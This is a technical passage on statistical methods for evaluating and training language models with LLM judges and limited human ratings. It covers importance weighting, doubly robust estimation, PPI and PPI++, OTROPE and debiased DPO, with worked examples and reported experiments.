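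DR and the direct method nearly tied largely because of how the experiment was designed. Landesberg and Narayan used calibrated judge scores in place of logged ratings, so their correction compared two fits of the same calibration function, one of them on slightly less data. These fits hardly differ, so the correction barely changed the estimate. The experiment is good evidence that raw weights do harm, but it doesn't show how DR would perform with many logged human ratings.

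### Why a larger effective sample size did not help

For the three targets that really differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size with raw weights was below 1% of the log. The weights for the larger Llama model spanned 130 orders of magnitude. Landesberg and Narayan therefore smoothed the weights. If the judge's score captures everything about a response that matters for its rating, the weights only have to correct the distribution of scores, so a function of the score can replace the product over tokens. They fitted one increasing and one decreasing function of the score, and mixed these with a constant weight of 1 to get the least variable estimate. The effective sample size rose to 82–95% of the log for these targets, but IPW still ranked policies no better than chance.

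They had expected smoothing to be enough. But weights that all equal 1 have a perfect effective sample size and simply return the logging policy's own average. More generally, if the weights average 1 and the effective sample size is a fraction $r$ of the log, the weights have variance $1/r-1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\hat V_{\text{IPW}}-\text{logged average}\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac1r-1}\;\times\;\text{standard deviation of the logged scores}.$$

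For the unhelpful policy, $r$ was 0.846 after smoothing. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75, roughly the value of the other policies, have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The smoothed estimate therefore couldn't fall below about 0.56, but the policy's value was at most about 0.48. This probably also explains why IPW's typical error was small even though its rankings were random. It gave every policy an estimate close to the logged average, which was nearly right for the similar policies but didn't help rank them.

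Landesberg and Narayan offer a different explanation, based on coverage. Take a set $T$ of prompts and responses that are typical of the target policy. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the target policy's responses that fall in $T$ and $\beta$ the share of the logging policy's. The correct weights in $T$ must contribute $\alpha$ to the average weight, but only a fraction $\beta$ of the log is there to carry them, so the average of $w^2$ is at least $\alpha^2/\beta$. If ratings in $T$ have a noise variance of at least $\sigma^2$, the standard error of IPW satisfies

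$$\text{SE}\ge\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within $T$. They chose $T$ so that $\alpha=0.9$ and advise against relying on logs alone if $\beta$ is below 70%, a threshold meant for about 5,000 rows and differences of about 0.02 between policies. The policy with a new random seed passed, at 80%. The modified prompt had 49% and the larger model 19%.

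The bound is sound, but coverage seems to be the smaller part of the problem. The coverage factor $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is only 1.3 for the modified prompt and 2.1 for the larger model, but the reported multipliers on $\sigma/\sqrt n$ were 61 and 24, so the policy with better coverage had the worse bound. The rest of each multiplier must come from the mismatch inside $T$, and any estimate of that mismatch depends on the same unreliable token probabilities. An analyst who checks only $\beta$ could therefore badly underestimate the standard error.

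Smoothed weights can get below this limit only by introducing bias. The DR estimator is also subject to the limit if its correction uses logged ratings and the correct weights, because the noise in individual ratings remains.

Exact probabilities wouldn't solve the problem. In a simulation with perfectly known weights, Landesberg and Narayan lengthened the responses from 25 to 400 tokens. When the policies differed by a medium or large amount, $\beta$ fell from above 80% to below 1%, and IPW's typical error rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error of the direct method with new responses stayed near 0.01.

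### Testing whether the judge's calibration carries over

The direct method requires the average of $Y-f(S)$ to be zero under the new policy, which the developer can test by having trusted raters score a random sample of that policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 ratings per policy. In their experiment, the average was close to zero for three of the targets but −0.31 for the unhelpful policy, because the calibrated judge had overrated misleading answers by almost a third of the scale. When a policy fails the test, they recommend recalibrating the judge on that policy's responses or declining to report its value.

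Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 100 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the judge's errors, the standard error is 0.025, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss a shift of 0.05 in the average error about half the time. Many new versions of a model differ from the old one by less than 0.05. The test also checks only the average error, so a judge that overrates medical answers and underrates legal ones could pass.

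They repeated the exercise on 257 programming problems, using unit tests to determine whether the code was correct. The test showed that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 6.5 percentage points. They attribute this to the model judging itself, but its code was also worse than the code used for calibration, and a judge that overlooks mistakes would produce the same result. For the two policies that passed this test, calibration cut the typical error by 18% with 49 labels and by 60% with 244. This was an easy case. The two policies solved 87.2% and 87.4% of the problems and the policy used for calibration solved 87.4%, so assuming that all three performed equally well would have been wrong by at most 0.2 points.

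A more basic weakness of the main experiment is that it treats GPT-5 as the truth. The judge and GPT-5 came from the same company and received identical instructions, so any preference they share counts as accuracy. Landesberg and Narayan also develop the software that implements the method, and its current documentation, *CJE*, describes the Arena experiment as "a model-reference study, not human validation". The documentation also includes some evidence from physicians' grades of answers to health questions. In a single retrospective run, two raw judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13 points, while calibrated estimates using 5% of the labels came within about 2 points of the result from all the labels.

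The developers have not always preferred the direct method. An early version of the documentation, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, described DR as the most accurate mode and recommended it for high-stakes decisions. The current software no longer includes DR or importance weighting, which remain available only in an old release.

### Reweighting by meaning

Two responses can say the same thing in different words, and a human would rate them alike even if one model would almost never produce the other's exact wording. Xiang and colleagues use this in OTROPE, a method they published in September 2026 that needs no token probabilities. It starts from $n$ responses by an old model with human ratings $y_i$, and $N$ responses by the new model without ratings. A separate model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.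 With $\hat m$ as the judge's prediction, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{OT}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat m(\tilde x_j,\tilde a_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

where the tildes mark the new model's responses. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another at the least cost. The method picks the weights that make the rated responses as cheap as possible to move onto the new ones, with distance between embeddings as the cost.

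Without smoothing, the optimal plan matches each new response to its nearest rated one, because the weights are free to vary. Suppose the judge gives ten new responses an average score of 0.70. Seven are closest to a rated response that the judge overrated by 0.2, and three are closest to one that it rated correctly. The correction is then −0.14, and the estimate is 0.56. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the matching so that each new response draws on several neighbours.

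The method requires responses to overlap in meaning rather than in wording. The rated responses must cover every region of the embedding space where the new model's responses fall, and the judge's error must change gradually across that space. If the error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the correction is off by at most $L$ times the transport distance that remains after weighting. The estimate converges to the true value if both conditions hold, or if the judge's predictions converge to the true ratings everywhere. This makes it doubly robust in a somewhat different sense from the original estimator.

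The guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow. One term in the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is the effective number of dimensions the embeddings fill. Xiang and colleagues estimate $d_0$ at 24 to 29 on their data. With $d_0 = 24$, halving that term takes about 17 million times as many human ratings. The actual error may shrink faster than this bound.

The experiments used human preferences between pairs of responses and defined a model's value as its win rate against a pool of opponents. On Chatbot Arena data, the rated responses came from Koala-13B, an old model, and the target models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which won 75.5% and 60.7% of their comparisons. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, one target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five small language models acted as judges, and a network trained on the rated responses combined their judgments. The table shows the average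 error in percentage points over ten repetitions.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| DR | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Judge plus unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

The unweighted correction adds the judge's average error on the rated responses, as in prediction-powered inference. OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, and a further test on RewardBench 2 suggests it needs both of its parts. On that test, using only the combined judges gave an error of 25.6 points, using only the human ratings with transport weights gave 25.8, and the full method gave 7.1.

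These results are encouraging, but the size of OTROPE's advantage depends on choices a user would have to make without knowing the answer. When Xiang and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 64 dimensions instead of 128, OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, barely better than DR's 8.1. When they replaced the embeddings with simple word counts, the errors for GPT-4 fell to 2.3 points for DR and 1.3 for OTROPE. DR with word counts therefore had less than half the error of OTROPE with embeddings. The representation of the text seems to matter at least as much as the choice of estimator. Xiang and colleagues also set the amount of smoothing separately for each target.

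OTROPE beat one practical version of DR, but a version with better weights might do better. The models' token probabilities were unavailable, so the DR weights came from a classifier trained to distinguish the new model's responses from the old one's. Another option is to learn the weights directly with the Riesz loss, as Guerdan and colleagues did.

The coverage condition looks doubtful on RewardBench 2, where a typical response from the target was almost six times as far from the nearest rated response as from the nearest other response by the target. OTROPE still had the smallest error, but its errors varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the simulations, Xiang and colleagues gave OTROPE a two-dimensional embedding that already contained the feature determining the outcome. With a large shift and 1,000 rated cases, its estimate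 was still off by about 2.7 on a true value of 8.

### When to use DR for free text

If the developer can run the new model and pay for some trusted ratings, generating new responses is usually better than reweighting logged ones. In the Arena experiment, the modified system prompt had an effective sample size of about 30, or 0.6% of the 4,961 logged responses. Even if people had rated the whole log, reweighting it would have been roughly as informative as having them rate 30 new responses. *CJE* recommends at least 20 randomly chosen ratings for each policy being compared. With those ratings, the developer can check the judge on each policy's own responses instead of assuming that an old calibration still holds.

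DR with token probabilities is worth trying when the outputs are short, such as a label or a choice of tool, or when the new model barely differs from the old one. As with a router, the system should record the probabilities when it acts, and the analyst should first test them by using the logging policy as the target policy.

Logged ratings are also valuable when the outcome can't be collected again. For example, raters can tell whether a new answer looks helpful, but not whether last month's user would have come back the next day. The log is then the only source of true outcomes. A DR estimate based on the responses' meaning or judge scores can use those outcomes to correct the judge if the new responses are similar enough to rated ones. Otherwise, the estimate depends on the judge alone, and a small live test would be more informative than further reweighting.

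Agents that act on real systems are harder to evaluate because a new run may be slow, expensive or dangerous. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on logged runs and letting the new agent act inside it, which avoids importance weights. The simulator becomes part of the outcome model, and the log has no data for correcting the simulator's errors in situations that earlier agents never reached.

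## Combining an automated judge with a few human ratings

A developer who can run a new model can also choose which of its answers people rate. If the developer chooses at random, every answer has the same known chance of being rated. The propensity model is then correct by design, and the DR estimator is unbiased with any judge as its outcome model. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, is almost exactly this estimator.

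Suppose an LLM judge scores 9,800 answers and gives them an average of 0.80. Human raters score 200 other answers, which the developer picked at random, and give them an average of 0.70. The judge's average on those 200 is 0.82, so it overrates them by 0.12, and PPI subtracts that amount from the average on the large set:

$$0.80-(0.82-0.70)=0.68 .$$

The same estimate can be calculated starting from the human ratings, which average 0.70. The judge's scores for those 200 answers average 0.02 higher than its scores for the rest, so subtracting this difference again gives 0.68.

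With $n$ rated and $N$ unrated answers, human ratings $Y$ and judge scores $S$, the formula is

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}}=\bar S_N+\big(\bar Y_n-\bar S_n\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the unrated or the rated answers. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, work out the link with the DR estimator. With a constant propensity of $n/(n+N)$, the DR estimator averages the judge's scores over all 10,000 answers instead of the 9,800 unrated ones. In the example, that changes the estimate from 0.6800 to 0.6804.

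Leaving out the correction is risky even if the judge is accurate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a model that judges other models on yes-or-no questions, when each of those models correctly answers every question the judge does. The judge's labels then rank the models in exactly the reverse of the correct order, because every additional question that a better model gets right counts as a disagreement with the judge.

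### What a bad judge costs

Because the developer picked the rated answers at random, the judge's average on them differs from its average on the rest only by chance. The difference $\bar S_N-\bar S_n$ is zero on average even if the scores are nonsense, so the estimate stays unbiased. A bad judge does add noise. The variance of the PPI estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-S)}{n}.$$

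If the scores follow the human ratings closely, $Y-S$ varies less than $Y$, and the interval is narrower than with the human ratings alone. If the scores are uncorrelated with the ratings, $\operatorname{Var}(Y-S)$ is $\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\operatorname{Var}(S)$, and the interval is wider than if the developer had ignored the judge.

PPI++ deals with this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$:

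$$\hat V_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\big(\bar S_N-\bar S_n\big).$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives PPI and $\lambda=0$ gives the plain average of the human ratings. Any value fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,S)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(S)} .$$

To see the effect, suppose that people would like 70% of all the answers. An informative judge approves 95% of the answers people like and 45% of those they dislike, or 80% overall. A useless judge approves 80% of answers at random. With 200 human ratings and 9,800 unrated answers, the standard errors in percentage points are:

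| Method | Informative judge | Useless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| PPI | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| PPI++ | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The best $\lambda$ is 0.64 for the informative judge and 0 for the useless one.

In practice the analyst has to estimate $\lambda$ from the human ratings, which the software package ppi_py does by default. Angelopoulos and colleagues' theory that tuning is essentially never worse than ignoring the judge applies to large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2026) examines that claim for finite samples. If ratings and judge scores are normally distributed and the supply of judge scores is unlimited, classical regression theory shows that using an estimated $\lambda$ lowers the variance only if the correlation between ratings and scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. That threshold is 0.19 with 30 ratings and 0.07 with 200. Falling below it does little harm, since even a useless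 judge raises the variance by only about 4% with 30 ratings.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have an older correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the judge approves a share $p$ of all answers, a share $q_1$ of the good ones and rejects a share $q_0$ of the bad ones, the true share of good answers is

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

For the informative judge, this gives $(0.80+0.55-1)/0.50=0.70$, the correct value. But the analyst must estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from the 200 rated answers, and dividing by 0.50 doubles the effect of any error in the numerator. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the formula is less precise than the human ratings alone.

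Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that Rogan–Gladen always has a larger variance than PPI in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also derive the efficient estimator for a random rated subset. It is the DR estimator again, with the average human rating at each judge score, $\mathbb E[Y\mid S]$, as its outcome model. (Causal Judge Evaluation used a calibrated judge of this kind, mostly without the correction.)

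PPI implicitly assumes that the average human rating at each judge score equals that score, and PPI++ assumes that it is a linear function of the score. When both the judge and the raters only approve or reject, the judge has only two possible scores, so a straight line always fits. PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ then has the same large-sample variance as the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood, so a more complicated formula would not improve large-sample precision.

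When the judge scores answers from 1 to 5, the relationship between its scores and human ratings may be nonlinear. An answer that scores 5 might be far better than one that scores 4, while answers that score 2 and 3 hardly differ. In a simulation of this kind with three possible scores, Chen and colleagues found that all the corrected methods had about the right coverage, but flexible models of $\mathbb E[Y\mid S]$ gave the narrowest intervals. RePPI (recalibrated PPI) fits such a model by machine learning.

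Another test of the methods used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. A random tenth of the votes served as the labelled set, and the judge was GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2. For three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the judge's uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and intervals from PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

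But the plain average of 41 to 49 votes has a 90% interval only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the ordinary formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing here. This isn't very surprising, because the error rates Chen and colleagues report imply that the best of these judges could have helped as much as about 28% more votes, and the weakest as much as about 2% more. Fitting on so few votes adds noise that can easily cancel gains of that size.

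Rogan–Gladen may have one use that these comparisons don't cover. Suppose people rated only an old model's answers, and the new model is worse, so that people would like only 50% of its answers. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, it approves 70%. Rogan–Gladen returns the correct 50%, while subtracting the judge's old average error of 10 points gives 60%. This works only if the judge is as good at spotting the new model's bad answers as the old one's. A developer can't check that without rating some of the new answers, and once those ratings are available, PPI++ is the better choice.

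### Judges with bounded error

All of these methods estimate the judge's errors from the human ratings. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood, but restrict each error rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human ratings. This restriction reduces variance but introduces a little bias.

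On a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by over 30% when there were few labels. The root mean squared error fell by about 5% and 16%, respectively. The ranges come from the same labels as the rest of the fit, and Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover using the labels twice.

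The theory covers error rates that the analyst fixes in advance, and there the potential gain is much larger. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, the variances are

$$\text{PPI++: }\ \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{N}{n+N}\rho^2\Big),\qquad \text{known error rates: }\ \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac Nn\rho^2}.$$

When the judge's error rates are known, the variance of the estimate approaches zero as judge labels are added, whereas the variance of PPI++ levels off. For the informative judge, knowing the error rates exactly would reduce the standard error from 2.7 points to 0.8.

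Using the wrong rates can bias the estimate. If the analyst believed that this judge approves 50% of disliked answers when it really approves 45%, the estimate would be off by about 3 points. That error alone is larger than the standard error of PPI++, and more data wouldn't remove it. I would use this method for judges with a long record on very similar material, and PPI++ for a new model or a new kind of prompt, where it is safer.

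### How many human ratings a judge can save

In the running example, PPI++ makes 200 human ratings as informative as about 295. Unlimited judge labels would raise that only to 298. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge and the raters both give approve-or-reject labels, no unbiased estimator that uses only these labels can multiply the value of the human ratings by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

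Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human ratings.

Suppose a new model answers 95% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 95% accurate. At best, the judge rejects all the wrong answers, which are 5% of the total, and wrongly rejects another 5%. Only half of its rejections are then correct, and combining its verdicts with the human ratings gives an estimate as precise as one from 1.9 times as many human ratings alone. The gain is smaller if some of the judge's mistakes are wrong answers it accepts.

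A high agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of a judge's usefulness. A judge that rejected 5% of this model's answers at random would agree with the human labels 90.5% of the time and have the correct average, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain on real data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge of chatbot answers on MT-Bench, it approached two for some models but never reached it. The gain increased somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts, slightly exceeding two for a model a little weaker than the judge.

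The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. Judging may be easier when the judge can run tests on a program or look up the reference answer.

Later work mostly fits within the bound. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a budget among several judges or other cheap measurements and reports lower errors than existing methods in three language-model evaluations. Combining judges can raise $\rho$, but Dorner and colleagues' result for graded scores also applies to a combined score, so PPI++ is still limited to a factor of two if the combination is no more accurate than the model being evaluated. Shen and colleagues' method can exceed that limit because it allows bias and can use outside knowledge of the judge.

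### Ranking metrics and picking the best answer

Search engines and recommenders need a further step because people rate individual results, while the developer wants a score for the whole list. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies PPI++ to Precision@K, the share of the top $K$ results that are relevant. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and the method calculates an expected score for each query by summing over all $2^K$ patterns of relevant and irrelevant results. For Precision@K, this sum equals the average of the $K$ probabilities. The correction then compares human and judge scores query by query, which is the right unit because results for the same query are related.

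On a public set of shopping searches with 30 human-labelled queries, adding judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced the standard error of Precision@4 from 4.45 to 3.50. Achieving the same reduction with human labels alone would take about 18 more labelled queries, or 1.6 times as many in total. Judging 60,000 queries cost $946, but judging 3,000 gave nearly the same standard error and would have cost about $47. Beyond roughly 100 judged queries for each human-labelled one, judging more barely reduces the error.

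Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a production search system from 100 human labels. A live test confirmed the order, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The correct ranking is encouraging, although a random guess would get it right one time in six.

PPI corrects an average but leaves individual scores unchanged, so it doesn't help a developer who uses the judge to pick the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this use on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the correlation came from some prompts having better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt,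 the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave the same score to two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with pairs, using the judge to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

### When the rated answers are not a random sample

Everything so far assumes that the rated answers are a random sample. A developer can send raters a random sample, but they may not rate all of it. Suppose a fifth of the answers concern sensitive subjects. People like 75% of the ordinary answers and 50% of the sensitive ones, or 70% overall, while the automated judge's approval rate is 80% for both. If raters skip three quarters of the sensitive answers, the ratings that come back average 73.5%. The judge's average is 80% on both the rated answers and the full set, so PPI doesn't correct for the skipping and returns 73.5%. PPI++ gives the same estimate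 for every $\lambda$. If the skipping continues, collecting more ratings narrows the interval around 73.5% instead of the true 70%.

If $e(X)$ is the chance that an answer gets a rating, the bias of PPI is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(e(X),\,Y-S\big)}{\mathbb E[e(X)]}.$$

This is another case of the product bias. Skipping causes no bias if the judge overrates every kind of answer by the same amount, because the correction is then right whichever answers people rate. But here the judge overrates ordinary answers by 5 points and sensitive ones by 30. Tuning can make the bias worse because, with $\lambda$ below 1, the estimate uses only part of the judge's information about which answers are missing.

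Counting each sensitive rating four times would bring the estimate back to 70%. The ppi_py package accepts such weights, but the analyst has to know or estimate them.

Raters can also differ from users. Guerdan and colleagues took a rater pool from DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, and compared it with the US population. They report that 65% of the raters had a college degree, compared with 38% of the population, and 46% were aged 18 to 28, compared with 25%. PPI applied to such ratings estimates the opinions of this pool, which may differ from those of the users.

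### Judges that play the part of a rater

Guerdan and colleagues designed their estimator for both problems. They tell the judge to rate an answer as a person of a given gender, race, age and education would, and call the result a persona rating. A persona rating costs little, so the analyst can get one for every combination of user and answer in the target population.

Persona ratings are often poor substitutes for real ones, so the method doesn't take them at face value. It gives them to an outcome model $\hat m$ as one more input, next to the rater's characteristics and a numerical representation of the text. The analyst fits this model to the human ratings. With $x$ for the rater and the content together, and $p$ for the persona rating, the estimate is

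$$\hat V=\frac1{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat m(x_i,p_i)+\frac1{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}r_j\,\hat w(x_j)\big(y_j-\hat m(x_j,p_j)\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the target population, $j$ over the cases sent to raters, and $r_j=1$ if the rater completed the rating. The weight $\hat w$ is the one they learn with the Riesz loss. If a combination of person and content is twice as common among users as among raters, and raters complete it half the time, each completed rating should count four times. PPI is the special case in which the two populations are the same and everyone is equally likely to respond.

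The estimator still requires the data to meet the usual conditions. If the people most offended by an answer close the page without rating it, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from other users, persona ratings can't make up for their missing ratings.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with 40 trials in each setting:

- The synthetic data had known nuisance functions, with 2,500 cases each in the source and the target.
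- PRISM supplied 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 produced the "human" helpfulness ratings on a scale of 1 to 100. The source conversations were about controversial topics and the target ones were unguided.
- DICES supplied 300 conversations with 25 real human safety ratings each, on a scale of 1 to 4. The source conversations involved one type of harm and the target ones several.

The tests varied the difference between source and target, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the persona ratings. In the main tests, the persona ratings were human ratings with controlled errors added. The table shows the average absolute error and, in brackets, how often the 95% interval contained the true value.

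| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 0.73 (6%) | 1.30 (0%) | 0.10 (0%) |
| Average of persona ratings | 0.37 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) | 0.34 (0%) |
| PPI++ | 0.69 (3%) | 1.03 (0%) | 0.06 (1%) |
| RePPI | 0.10 (56%) | 0.63 (66%) | 0.04 (40%) |
| DR, separate weight models | 0.07 (85%) | 0.68 (82%) | 0.05 (32%) |
| DR, Riesz-loss weights | 0.03 (100%) | 0.46 (93%) | 0.02 (86%) |

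PPI++ did badly because its intervals were narrow and centered too far from the true value. On DICES, they were 0.03 wide on average, while the typical estimate was off by 0.06. The two DR versions differ only in how they learn the weights, so the table is also direct evidence for the Riesz loss on text. On DICES, the DR version that fits separate models had lower coverage than RePPI, which uses no weights.

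The DR intervals became unreliable when the persona ratings were poor or the source and target differed too much. On PRISM and DICES, coverage was adequate only when the correlation between persona and human ratings was about 0.65 or higher. The real judges had lower correlations. On DICES, GPT-5's was 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.23. Coverage with real judges was still well above RePPI's, and several of these judges matched the results for artificial persona ratings with a correlation of 0.6, so the correlation alone doesn't determine whether an interval is reliable.

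The coverage also depended on tuning. Guerdan and colleagues chose a smaller network partly because it improved coverage across different amounts of shift, and measuring coverage requires knowing the true answer. A developer who doesn't know it will probably get somewhat worse results. If a developer can recruit even a small random sample of actual users and get nearly all of them to respond, using PPI++ with those ratings avoids the need to estimate weights.

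## Correcting biased or selectively given preference labels

Developers also use preference labels to train models, so a bias in the labels can become part of a model's behavior. Three faults are common, and each needs a different nuisance model:

- An AI annotator may choose differently from people. Its labels then serve as the outcome model, and a smaller set of human labels corrects their errors.
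- The human-labelled comparisons may come from the wrong prompts or from another model's responses. The analyst needs importance weights that make them resemble the comparisons of interest.
- Most users give no feedback, and those who do may be unusual. The analyst needs a propensity model for giving feedback.

### The loss of direct preference optimization

After fitting a reward model, developers usually look for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, combines the two steps. It starts from the second step's goal, which is to maximize

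$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL measures the distance between the two policies and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry equation, leaving the reward difference

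$$h=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

With $z=1$ if the rater preferred $a$ and $z=0$ if the rater preferred $b$, the DPO loss for one comparison is

$$\ell(\pi,z)=-z\log\sigma(h)-(1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(h)\big),\qquad \sigma(h)=\frac1{1+e^{-h}}.$$

This is the ordinary loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the language model's probabilities in place of a separate reward model. Training lowers it by making preferred responses more likely, relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, than rejected ones.

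### Correcting the loss with human labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start with $N$ comparisons that an AI annotator labelled $\hat z$ and $n$ that have both an AI label and a human label $z$. Their debiased DPO (DDPO) minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\ell(\pi,\hat z_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big[\ell(\pi,z_i)-\ell(\pi,\hat z_i)\big].$$

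For any fixed policy, this is a doubly robust estimate of the average loss that human labels would give. It is prediction-powered inference applied to a training loss, with weights added.

The square bracket simplifies to $-(z_i-\hat z_i)\,h_i$. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers, but the AI annotator picks the long one 80% of the time. If $h$ is the policy's reward gap in favor of long answers, the average loss on AI labels is $-0.8h+\log(1+e^h)$. This is lowest at $h=1.39$, so training on these labels alone would favor long answers. The correction from the human labels adds $0.3h$ on average, which moves the minimum to $h=0$, where the policy favors neither length.

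The weight $w_i$ is the probability of the two responses under the model that generated the AI-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the model that generated the human-labelled pairs. Because it is a product over two whole responses, it can become extreme in the same way as the weights in Causal Judge Evaluation. It also doesn't account for differences in the mix of prompts between the two sets. If the human labels cover mostly medical questions and the AI labels mostly code, the analyst needs another weight for the prompts.

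Xia and colleagues bound how much human reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one. Up to a constant, the bound is

$$\frac1{\beta\epsilon}\Big(\sqrt{\frac vN}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\big\|\hat w-w\big\|\Big),$$

where $v$ measures the flexibility of the policies under consideration and $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. The last term multiplies the annotator's errors by the errors in the weights. As a number, the bound is useless for long texts. It requires the reference policy to give every response a probability of at least $\epsilon$, and a response of 400 tokens that each had a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-120}$. Nor would $\nu$ be zero for a perfect annotator, because two people who are undecided between a pair of responses disagree half the time.

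Their other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), does without the Bradley–Terry equation. It trains the policy to win as many comparisons as possible against the reference policy. At each step, an AI judge compares fresh responses from the two policies, and the method subtracts the judge's weighted average error on the human-labelled pairs. The bound on the lost win rate contains the product

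$$\Big\|\frac{\pi_H}{\hat\pi_H}-1\Big\|\cdot\big\|\hat g-g\big\|,$$

where $\pi_H$ is the model that wrote the human-labelled responses, $g$ is the probability that people prefer one response to another, and $\hat g$ is the judge's version of it. A fixed judge doesn't improve with more data, so the guarantee depends on knowing $\pi_H$. The theory also assumes that the method never has to clip a weight, which is unlikely once the policy has moved some way from $\pi_H$. (Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose a related objective for errors in the preference model or the reference policy.)

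To test DDPO, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset at random to imitate an AI annotator, then restored the true labels for a random fifth of the pairs. The table gives win rates in percent. Where there were two sampling settings, the figure is for the less random one. In the last row, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one supplied the "human" labels.

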